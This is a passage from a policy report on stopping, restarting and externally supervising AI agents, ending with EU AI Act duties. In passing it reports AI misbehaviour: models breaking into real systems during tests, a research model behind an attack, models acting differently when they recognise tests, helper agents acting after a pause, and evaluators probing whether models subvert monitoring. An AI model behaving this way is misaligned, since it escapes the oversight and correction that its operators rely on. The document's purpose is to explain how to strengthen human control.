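A retailer can avoid some of this confusion by deciding in advance who may order each kind of stop. It should let more people order the stops that can do less harm.

| Stop | Who may order it | Grounds | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold payments | Anyone who deals with customers | A suspicion they can explain in a sentence | The agent sorts claims; clerks release urgent refunds |
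| Pause the agent | Any clerk, the duty engineer, Marsh or Cole | An alert on the agreed list, or an action outside the mandate | Clerks decide the most urgent claims |
| Withdraw the agent | Price, the operations director | A fault that a pause has not resolved within a week | Clerks decide all claims; engineers preserve the logs |

Under the first row, a telephone assistant can act on what a customer has just reported without persuading an engineer. A mistaken hold delays some refunds by an hour or two. Withdrawal could disrupt the business for months, so it needs a more senior person and better evidence. If Price is unreachable, a named deputy should be able to decide. Otherwise the retailer would repeat the mistake the manufacturer made with its parts-ordering agent.

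Commands to stop a system also need protection against impostors. A fraudster who wanted to delay the retailer's refunds could email the agent in Marsh's name and tell it to shut down. The retailer should therefore put the controls in the payment system, behind staff logins, and never let the agent judge whether a command is genuine. But anyone should be able to stop equipment that can injure people. Perez gives the example of a child alone in a kitchen with an overheating oven that an AI agent controls. The child has no account, so the oven needs a manual switch.

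Staff have to practise stopping a system, because people often fail to do it even when the rules require it. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation finding that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although they are supposed to abandon all of them. The retailer's 3 a.m. drill tests whether an alert reaches someone who can pause the agent. In a fuller rehearsal, the retailer would keep the agent off for a working day, hand its claims to the clerks and then restart it. This costs money and inconveniences some customers, so the retailer might do it twice a year on a quiet weekday.

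### Shutting down a group of agents

Suppose the refund agent has started two helper agents, one to question couriers and another to write to customers. When the engineer pauses the refund agent, the second helper still has 40 letters to send, all refusing valid claims. It sends them because the procedure names only the refund agent, and pausing that agent doesn't stop its helpers.

The engineer should first block the creation of new agents, because otherwise the main agent may replace any helper that is stopped. The engineer should then revoke the credentials of the main agent and everything it has started, and after that cancel the jobs waiting in the payment and email systems. These credentials can be revoked together only if the retailer recorded which agent started which. The engineer should also copy the logs before shutting down any server that holds them. Finally, somebody has to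 watch the payment and email systems for, say, 15 minutes, because the agents' actions may continue after the agents are reported to have stopped.

A sudden stop can itself cause errors. The agent might have sent a £50 refund but not yet marked the order as refunded. A clerk who takes over the claim would think the customer was still owed the money and send another £50. The software should therefore finish or reverse any payment under way before it halts, and give the clerks a list of the ones it cannot resolve.

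Short-lived credentials help with forgotten agents. The expiry date in the retailer's register limits an agent to three months, but a helper's credential could last only 15 minutes, with a separate system renewing it while the main agent is authorised to run. A helper that the engineer misses would then lose access within 15 minutes of that authorisation ending. However, a fault in the renewal system would halt every agent at once, including those doing useful work. Perez discusses a similar idea for computer chips, which would stop working unless someone periodically renewed their authorisation.

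None of these measures work on agents that belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to recognise the limits of what they can do alone. The retailer cannot stop the courier's agent, but it can close its own connection to that agent and telephone the courier. In 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers had to cooperate voluntarily to contain the Conficker computer worm, and a participant recalled that the group could not force any member to act. Perez found no existing law that requires companies sharing a deployment to cooperate in stopping it, and would require everyone whose help is needed to stop it to agree on a binding plan before deployment. A retailer could put a simple version of such a plan in its contracts, with a telephone number that somebody answers at night and a promise to suspend the connection within an hour.

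### Working without the agent

The decision to stop a system is much easier if its work can continue without it. Suppose the refund agent decides 90 claims a day and a clerk needs 12 minutes to decide one from the beginning. Replacing the agent takes 18 hours of work a day, or three clerks with six usable hours each. If the retailer can spare only two clerks, they will decide 60 claims a day and the backlog will grow by 30 a day, reaching 210 after a week.

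While the agent is stopped, the retailer can process claims more slowly than the agent normally does. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI failure, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. The refund desk's minimum might be to answer every safety report on the same day and decide all other claims within ten days. Two clerks could meet that minimum for about three weeks. By then the backlog would reach 630 claims, a new claim would wait about ten days, and the retailer would need to have restarted the agent or found a third clerk.

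The fallback has to work without the system it replaces. If the agent is the only way to search the courier's records, even a large staff of clerks can't decide claims without it. The clerks also need recent practice, which the accounting firm's employees no longer had when they lost their software. The full-day rehearsal gives the clerks some practice and can reveal a missing password or an out-of-date form.

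Another AI model can serve as a fallback, as Opus 4.8 did for Fable 5's users. Switching to another model is quick and cheap, but the substitute may share the fault that caused the stop, especially if the same company trained both models on similar data. The retailer should test the substitute on old complaints before it is needed, and still keep enough clerks to provide the minimum service.

### Conditions for restarting

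Aviation has the clearest rules on restarting. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes and before any investigation had established the cause. They lifted the order in November 2020, once they had specified the changes each aircraft needed before flying again. When regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires, operators also had to modify the battery system before flights could resume. In both cases, the return to service depended on proof that the risk had been removed. Neither order set a date for it or required the accident investigations to be complete.

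That standard is harder to meet with an AI model, because engineers may never learn exactly why it behaved as it did. They can sometimes keep the model away from the cases it is known to get wrong, without repairing it. If the refund agent has been refusing valid claims for parcels left with neighbours, for example, the retailer could send all such claims to a clerk and restart the agent for everything else.

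Before restarting, the retailer might require the following:

- Cole's team has identified the cause or blocked the action that did the harm.
- The agent has matched the clerks on at least 97 of 100 old claims of the kind it got wrong.
- Clerks have reopened the claims that the agent wrongly refused.
- Cole, and not Marsh, has confirmed all this in writing.
- For the first two weeks, a clerk approves every refusal, and anyone may pause the agent again.

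Marsh is under pressure to clear the backlog, so she should not certify the restart. If she hurries, the trouble may return, as it did after OpenAI's quick repair of its internal service in July 2026. Strict conditions also lengthen the backlog, since each extra day of testing adds 30 claims if only two clerks are available. The retailer should write the conditions before the first stop, when nobody is impatient yet.

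### The cost of stopping wrongly

An unnecessary stop can do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a similar order, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The Fable 5 withdrawal was much shorter, but Lawfare argues that it lost American developers the trust of users abroad, and a Japanese laboratory promptly advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls".

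For a small and reversible stop, a rough calculation is often enough. Pausing makes sense when

chance that the problem is real × harm the pause would prevent > cost of the pause

Suppose that at 2 a.m. the agent starts paying refunds to an unusual number of new customers. If this is fraud, the retailer could lose up to its daily cap of £4,000. Pausing the agent until 9 a.m. would delay refunds to some honest customers and cost about £150 in staff time and apologies. That is 3.75 per cent of the possible loss, so the engineer should pause the agent even if the chance of fraud is only one in twenty. This policy would save money even though most of the pauses would prove unnecessary.

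Pausing a system is harder to justify when people depend on it. If a hospital pauses a tool that puts urgent scans at the top of the queue, a patient with a bleed on the brain may wait longer for a radiologist. The hospital would need stronger evidence for the pause, or a fallback good enough to reduce the harm it causes. This calculation also depends on accurate estimates, so it can't settle cases like Fable 5, where the two sides disagreed about both the danger and the downsides of stopping.

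Organisations also have to decide how to treat people who stop a system unnecessarily. Railways fine passengers who pull the alarm without reasonable cause, and one British operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018. The retailer should likewise discipline an employee who pauses the agent as a prank. But it should not reprimand a clerk who pauses the agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong. That mistake costs the company about £150, and a reprimand would teach other clerks to wait until they were certain.

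## Supervision from outside the organisation

Ruth Cole can test the refund agent and a clerk can pause it, but nobody at the retailer can see how the developer trained the underlying model or what the model did in the developer's tests. The retailer has to take the developer's word for both unless a third party has checked.

A developer can misjudge its own system without meaning to mislead anyone. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search its test records for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and the agent found only three of the four. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the omission in August while preparing files for METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million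 transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Companies also have an interest in how people interpret their evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's account of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. This reading suited the company, since a test set-up is much easier to repair than a model. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

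Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing how dangerous its models are. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, but maintained that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes the change to uncertainty after the recent incidents. Anthropic was candid about this, but a rating that can change without new evidence depends heavily on the judgement of whoever sets it. The company also had Claude Mythos 5 review the report and gave it access to internal documents and messages. Since Mythos 5 was one of the models being assessed, its review can't replace an outsider's.

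### Auditors, evaluators and supervisors

Internal auditors work for the company they check, even when they report to its board. Outside supervisors differ in what they can see, who pays them, what they may publish and whether they can stop anything. The table gives a typical arrangement for each type of supervisor.

| | Auditor | Embedded evaluator | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Records it asks for, over an agreed period | Continuing access inside the company, close to an employee's | Continuing access that the company cannot withdraw |
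| Funding | Usually a fee from the company | The company, or the evaluator's own funds | The state, a levy or a pooled fund |
| Right to publish | An opinion in an agreed form | Its own reports, after redaction | Whatever the law or contract allows |
| Power to stop | None | None | Can order a halt |

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo evaluates AI models and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it was arguing for its own services. But its first reason is hard to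 dispute after the Hugging Face attack, which was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI had never put on sale.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, citing bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun to receive the promised access. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

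METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. This makes it harder for Anthropic to use redaction to hide an embarrassing result. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

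Another outside evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's own criteria require an evaluator to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, yet Anthropic is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic acknowledged when announcing the partnership that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has a second conflict of interest because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

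### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, each with its own task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.

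The fourth organisation, the nonprofit Transluce, will spend six weeks examining how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

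OpenAI may also request delays to publication and the redaction of confidential information. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in Apollo's case the redactions can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

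Transluce faces the tightest restriction. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. Although OpenAI has no general veto over the report, this rule in effect lets it veto part of the report. If Transluce found that a successor to the July research model was inclined to attack other companies, its full report would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Hugging Face would not learn of the finding from Transluce.

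Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. These limits would hinder assessors in a case like the one in May 2026, when one OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet but the people able to act had not heard about it. An outsider is most likely to discover such a gap by talking to both groups.

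OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

### What METR found

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out five days after the company announced the new access, but METR did the review without that access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It was written under older terms that let the company veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither. The review is therefore evidence of what a skilled outsider can learn from a company's unpublished account of itself, without inspecting its systems.

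Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, so the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

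Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they could not establish whether the internal report was complete, because they had no logs or staff interviews to compare it with.

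METR had much more information for its next review, including extensive non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The two reviews examined different risks, so the sharper finding cannot be attributed to better access alone.

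Outside checks have also exposed more ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, found a miscounted survey response, and concluded that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company. METR also lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat a developer's internal monitoring, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, and found new vulnerabilities both times. METR could not have required the company to fix anything in any of these cases.

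### A supervisor who can stop things

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison with bank supervision leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor can escalate a concern from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who works on site and has the right to publish has none of these powers.

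Under the proposal, all participating developers would pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body, so that no developer paid its own supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to its board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the developer's chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them.

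The time limits need to be short enough for a concern to reach the independent body before the decision takes effect. Suppose a supervisor discovers, ten days before a release, that the developer's monitoring does not cover one of the model's tools. If the senior person has three days to respond and the board has four, the independent body can still hold the release. If each has two weeks, the model will be released before the concern reaches the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore allow a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. They would also give the developer a fast appeal and require the supervisor to record decisions not to act.

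The independent body does not exist, and a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business, which would bind developers that need them. They accept that binding unwilling developers will require legislation. Perez likewise proposes giving supervisors and evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a stop would depend. In the meantime, a developer can publish a map of who holds each power and who can override them, without waiting for its competitors.

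### Time to build and time to check

A supervisor can intervene in time only if checking keeps up with development. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two figures for each new generation of system. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review defined in advance. The review covers what the system can do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

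Suppose a developer spends six months building each generation of an AI system and outside reviewers spend three months checking it. Comparing the two periods may reveal review debt, meaning findings about one generation that are still unresolved when the developer moves on to the next.

| Generation | New findings | Open findings, including earlier ones | Resolved before the next training run | Carried forward |
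|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Second | 10 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Third | 11 | 17 | 6 | 11 |

Checking each generation takes half as long as building it, so the ratio stays the same while the number of unresolved findings rises from three to 11. The count also doesn't measure how serious each finding is. One of the three left over from the first generation might be that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Until someone resolves that, good test results for the second and third generations are not reliable either.

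Another developer might build a system in three months and need six months to check it, but start no new training until it had dealt with every finding. Its ratio would look four times worse, even though it would carry no debt. The first developer could also improve its ratio by cutting its review from three months to one, but its systems would then be less well examined. The ratio therefore cannot measure safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues use it only as a warning that checking may be falling behind, and note that the length of a review does not show how good it is.

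Rosenbacke and colleagues put more weight on a rule, published in advance, about what a developer must finish before its next step. In the example, the rule might forbid a new training run while any finding that casts doubt on the tests remains unresolved. A developer that was the only one bound by the rule would fall behind its rivals, so the rule would become binding only once enough developers had signed the same contract. Developers could still start timing the building work late or define the review narrowly, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to time both.

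No developer has published such figures, but METR's November review gives a rough idea of the delay. The review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and appeared 16 weeks later, a period that includes the time Anthropic took to write its own report. By then, METR had published a summary of its pre-release tests of another model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### Credit Suisse and the Boeing 737 MAX

Bank supervision has failed even when the supervisor had strong powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening.

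A supervisor that hesitates to use its powers may need deadlines and a duty to explain inaction, while one with too few powers needs more. Bank supervisors may hesitate because the strongest measure against a large bank can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. An AI supervisor could face a similar choice if its only option were to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks depend on. Smaller powers, such as delaying a release or cutting off one tool, would be easier to use early. The US government's order against Fable 5 was not targeted in this way, and everyone lost access.

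Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people after the regulator had left Boeing to do safety checks itself. Delegating such checks is tempting because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and a regulator can rarely afford enough experts of its own. AI evaluators depend on developers in much the same way. Jurkovic and colleagues had to rely entirely on what Anthropic wrote, and even embedded evaluators will use the developer's tests, records and computers. A supervisor should therefore run some tests of its own and choose which records to examine.

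NASA has a stricter arrangement for software whose failure could kill astronauts. A separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks the software. Transluce's pilot meets this standard only in part. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and controls their access.

Another weakness of the comparison with banks is that a supervisor can check a bank's capital against a required minimum, but there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape control. The Credit Suisse and 737 MAX cases give good reasons to want a supervisor with independent checks and usable powers, but they do not show that one would succeed with AI.

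### Secrecy and expertise

Full publication could help attackers and reveal trade secrets, so some redaction is unavoidable, but it need not leave readers badly informed. Reviewing a different Anthropic report in March 2026, METR (2026) judged that disclosing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for the company without much improving public understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated whether redacted information had been important to its conclusions. In both cases, readers still have to trust METR about passages they cannot see.

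Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own view. This would also let readers identify evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company. METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It explained its methods in an appendix but withheld the prompts it had given to its AI tools.

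Cotra, who worked on that investigation, doubts that anyone has enough expertise to certify these systems yet. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. Access alone cannot solve these problems, and Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

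This objection is serious against a supervisor who would have to declare a model safe. It is weaker against one who stops a release because the monitoring has a gap or the promised tests are unfinished, since an outsider can verify both problems without a theory of alignment. But completing the tests would not make the model safe, and a supervisor who checked only procedures could approve a dangerous model because its developer had followed them.

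### Capture and legitimacy

Supervisors can come to share the outlook of the people they supervise. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

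The ties extend beyond METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Many of these organisations have benefited from money linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk, and some people hold posts at more than one. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

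METR's published findings are some evidence against the charge, since an organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's risk report far from adequate. But friendship and shared assumptions can also influence which questions an evaluator asks, and readers cannot detect that influence from the answers. A pooled fund would remove a company's control over evaluators' pay but leave personal relationships unchanged. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add fixed terms, declared interests and a cooling-off period before anyone moved between the supervisor and the developer. Because those rules would also exclude some of the few people qualified for the work, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest disclosing the remaining ties rather than claiming to eliminate them.

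Even an evaluator with no ties to the industry would need some right to overrule a company. Developers can grant that right by contract, as New York's banks did before the United States had a central bank, when they let their clearing house examine, suspend and expel members. But a contract among developers gives no say to the people who would be harmed if a supervisor let a dangerous system through, or who would lose a useful service if it stopped a safe one. A published list of powers, written reasons and an appeal would make a private supervisor less arbitrary, but the public would still have no say in choosing it. This is a strong reason to have legislators decide who holds the power to stop a system.

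## What the law requires of developers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act requires several measures for controlling AI, including risk management, logging, human oversight and monitoring. Most of these duties cover only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use falls within one of eight areas listed in an annex to the Act. Those areas include hiring, education and law enforcement.

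The retailer's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, even if it served customers in Ireland. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) sorts common kinds of agent by the laws they trigger. Customer-service agents that process refunds are mainly subject to transparency duties and data-protection law, unless a company also uses them in decisions about credit or insurance. The Act would not require the retailer to name Marsh as the agent's owner or to rehearse stopping it.

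### The dates now in force

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week earlier, a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus came into force and postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons: the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, national authorities were not ready, and keeping to the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

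| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty concerning staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, apart from the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in the annex, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
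| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Some private hiring systems may be exempt from the duties for years. If a supplier lawfully puts a system on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a supplier that launches a product in November 2027 can still sell new copies of it in 2029. This spares companies the expense of reworking products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged. A supplier may hesitate to fix a serious fault if the redesign would bring in the full set of duties.

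The omnibus also weakened an existing duty on developers and deployers to work towards a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee what any individual knows. The people who oversee high-risk systems will still need proper training under a separate rule. The National Law Review therefore warns businesses not to treat the omnibus as a broad pause in regulation.

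### A hiring system with two responsible companies

Suppose the retailer opens a warehouse near Dublin and buys software that ranks job applicants. Twelve hundred people apply for 60 jobs, and the software picks 120 of them for interview. Nannini and colleagues confirm that such recruitment systems are high-risk. Unless the exemption for older systems applies, the supplier and the retailer will divide the duties from December 2027 as follows.

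| Duty | Supplier (provider) | Retailer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks; test the software before sale | Follow the instructions; supply relevant and representative data where it controls the data |
| Logging | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the software | Appoint people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
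| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the software's life | Watch for risks, report them and suspend use |
| Information | Write the instructions | Tell applicants about the software; tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work |

The European Commission's *Article 9* treats risk management as a continuous process. The supplier must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, so it should expect some employers to reject everyone below the cut-off without opening a CV. It must set its measures and thresholds before testing, much as the retailer did for the refund agent. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure, and the supplier is the first to judge whether its own product qualifies.

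The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace what happened. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists the logs' purposes, including identifying risks and helping the developer and deployer monitor the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together. For example, a log may show when a recruiter accepted an AI-generated shortlist, but not whether she opened any CVs or knew she was supposed to check them.

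The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the retailer's duties. Suppose Nora Byrne, who runs recruitment in Dublin, finds that the software shortlisted 6 of the 300 applicants who had taken a career break of a year or more (2 per cent) and 114 of the other 900 (nearly 13 per cent). Women are more likely to have taken time out to look after children, so the ranking may discriminate unlawfully. Byrne can put individual applicants back on the list, but this does not fix the software. Once the retailer has reason to think that the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the software and, without undue delay, inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale.

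The supplier then has to use what it learns. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the supplier's monitoring after sale to "actively and systematically" gather and analyse relevant data, some of which may come from customers. If the supplier corrects the fault, Perez explains, it must inform the other deployers, who may have been rejecting people for the same reason. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, which leaves suppliers of hiring systems three months to use it before their duties begin.

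All this depends on Byrne having made the comparison. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the supplier's instructions. Perez objects that deployers get no independent way to find a risk. If the instructions do not mention career breaks, the retailer could follow them and never discover the problem, so it should specify its own checks before using the software.

Other laws already apply to the hiring software. Nannini and colleagues point to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Employers are also still bound by discrimination law when software draws up the shortlist. Member states and collective agreements may protect workers more than the AI Act does, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. A union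 at the warehouse could, for instance, negotiate a rule that the retailer cannot reject an applicant until a person has read their CV.

### The overseer's position

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the supplier must enable an overseer to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The overseer must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" through a stop button or similar procedure. The Act does not define a safe state. For hiring software that sends rejection letters, it would have to mean at least that the software stops sending them and that every application remains on file.

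Oversight is particularly important for risks that remain after the supplier has met its other obligations, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). Byrne therefore has to catch problems that engineers who know the software far better have missed or could not remove.

The supplier must also enable Byrne to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this emphasis on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement is difficult to enforce. The supplier could display a warning above every ranking, but if the retailer gave Byrne ten hours to review 1,200 applicants, she would still have only 30 seconds for each one. The low refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers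 also suggest that a warning may achieve little.

Article 26 does not list time among the things an overseer must have, and it leaves employers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could reasonably interpret "necessary support" to include enough time, but an explicit requirement would make employers' duty clearer.

Legal scholars sometimes call a person in Elish's moral crumple zone a "liability sponge". The Act's duties fall on the supplier and the retailer, so Byrne would not personally owe the fine for breaking them. But the supplier could argue that a competent overseer would have noticed the pattern, and the retailer could dismiss her for missing it. In *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a bachelor's thesis based on earlier literature, Jauhiainen (2025) argues that holding overseers accountable makes them process information more carefully. That may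 be true of overseers with enough time and authority. Before holding Byrne accountable, the retailer should record how long she had for each CV and whether anyone refused her request for help.

### Applying the Act to agents

EU lawmakers wrote the Act before AI agents came into wide use. It does not define an agent, but Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents meet its definition of an AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, whose developers and users have distinct roles. These assumptions hold less well for an agent that chooses its own steps and tools.

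Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with experiments in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These failures came from a series of decisions, and people could easily manipulate the agent, so checking each output for accuracy would have been a poor test of the agent's overall behaviour. Running a vending machine is also not a high-risk use, so most of the Act's duties would not have applied.

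Suppose the Dublin hiring software becomes an agent that writes to applicants, books interviews and records how recruiters respond to its suggestions. Within a month, although nobody has changed the underlying model, it has started to favour applicants who reply within an hour, which disadvantages shift workers. Nannini and colleagues find it difficult to distinguish adaptation that the supplier anticipated from a "substantial modification", which has further legal consequences. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, adding another human reviewer would not make such an agent lawful.

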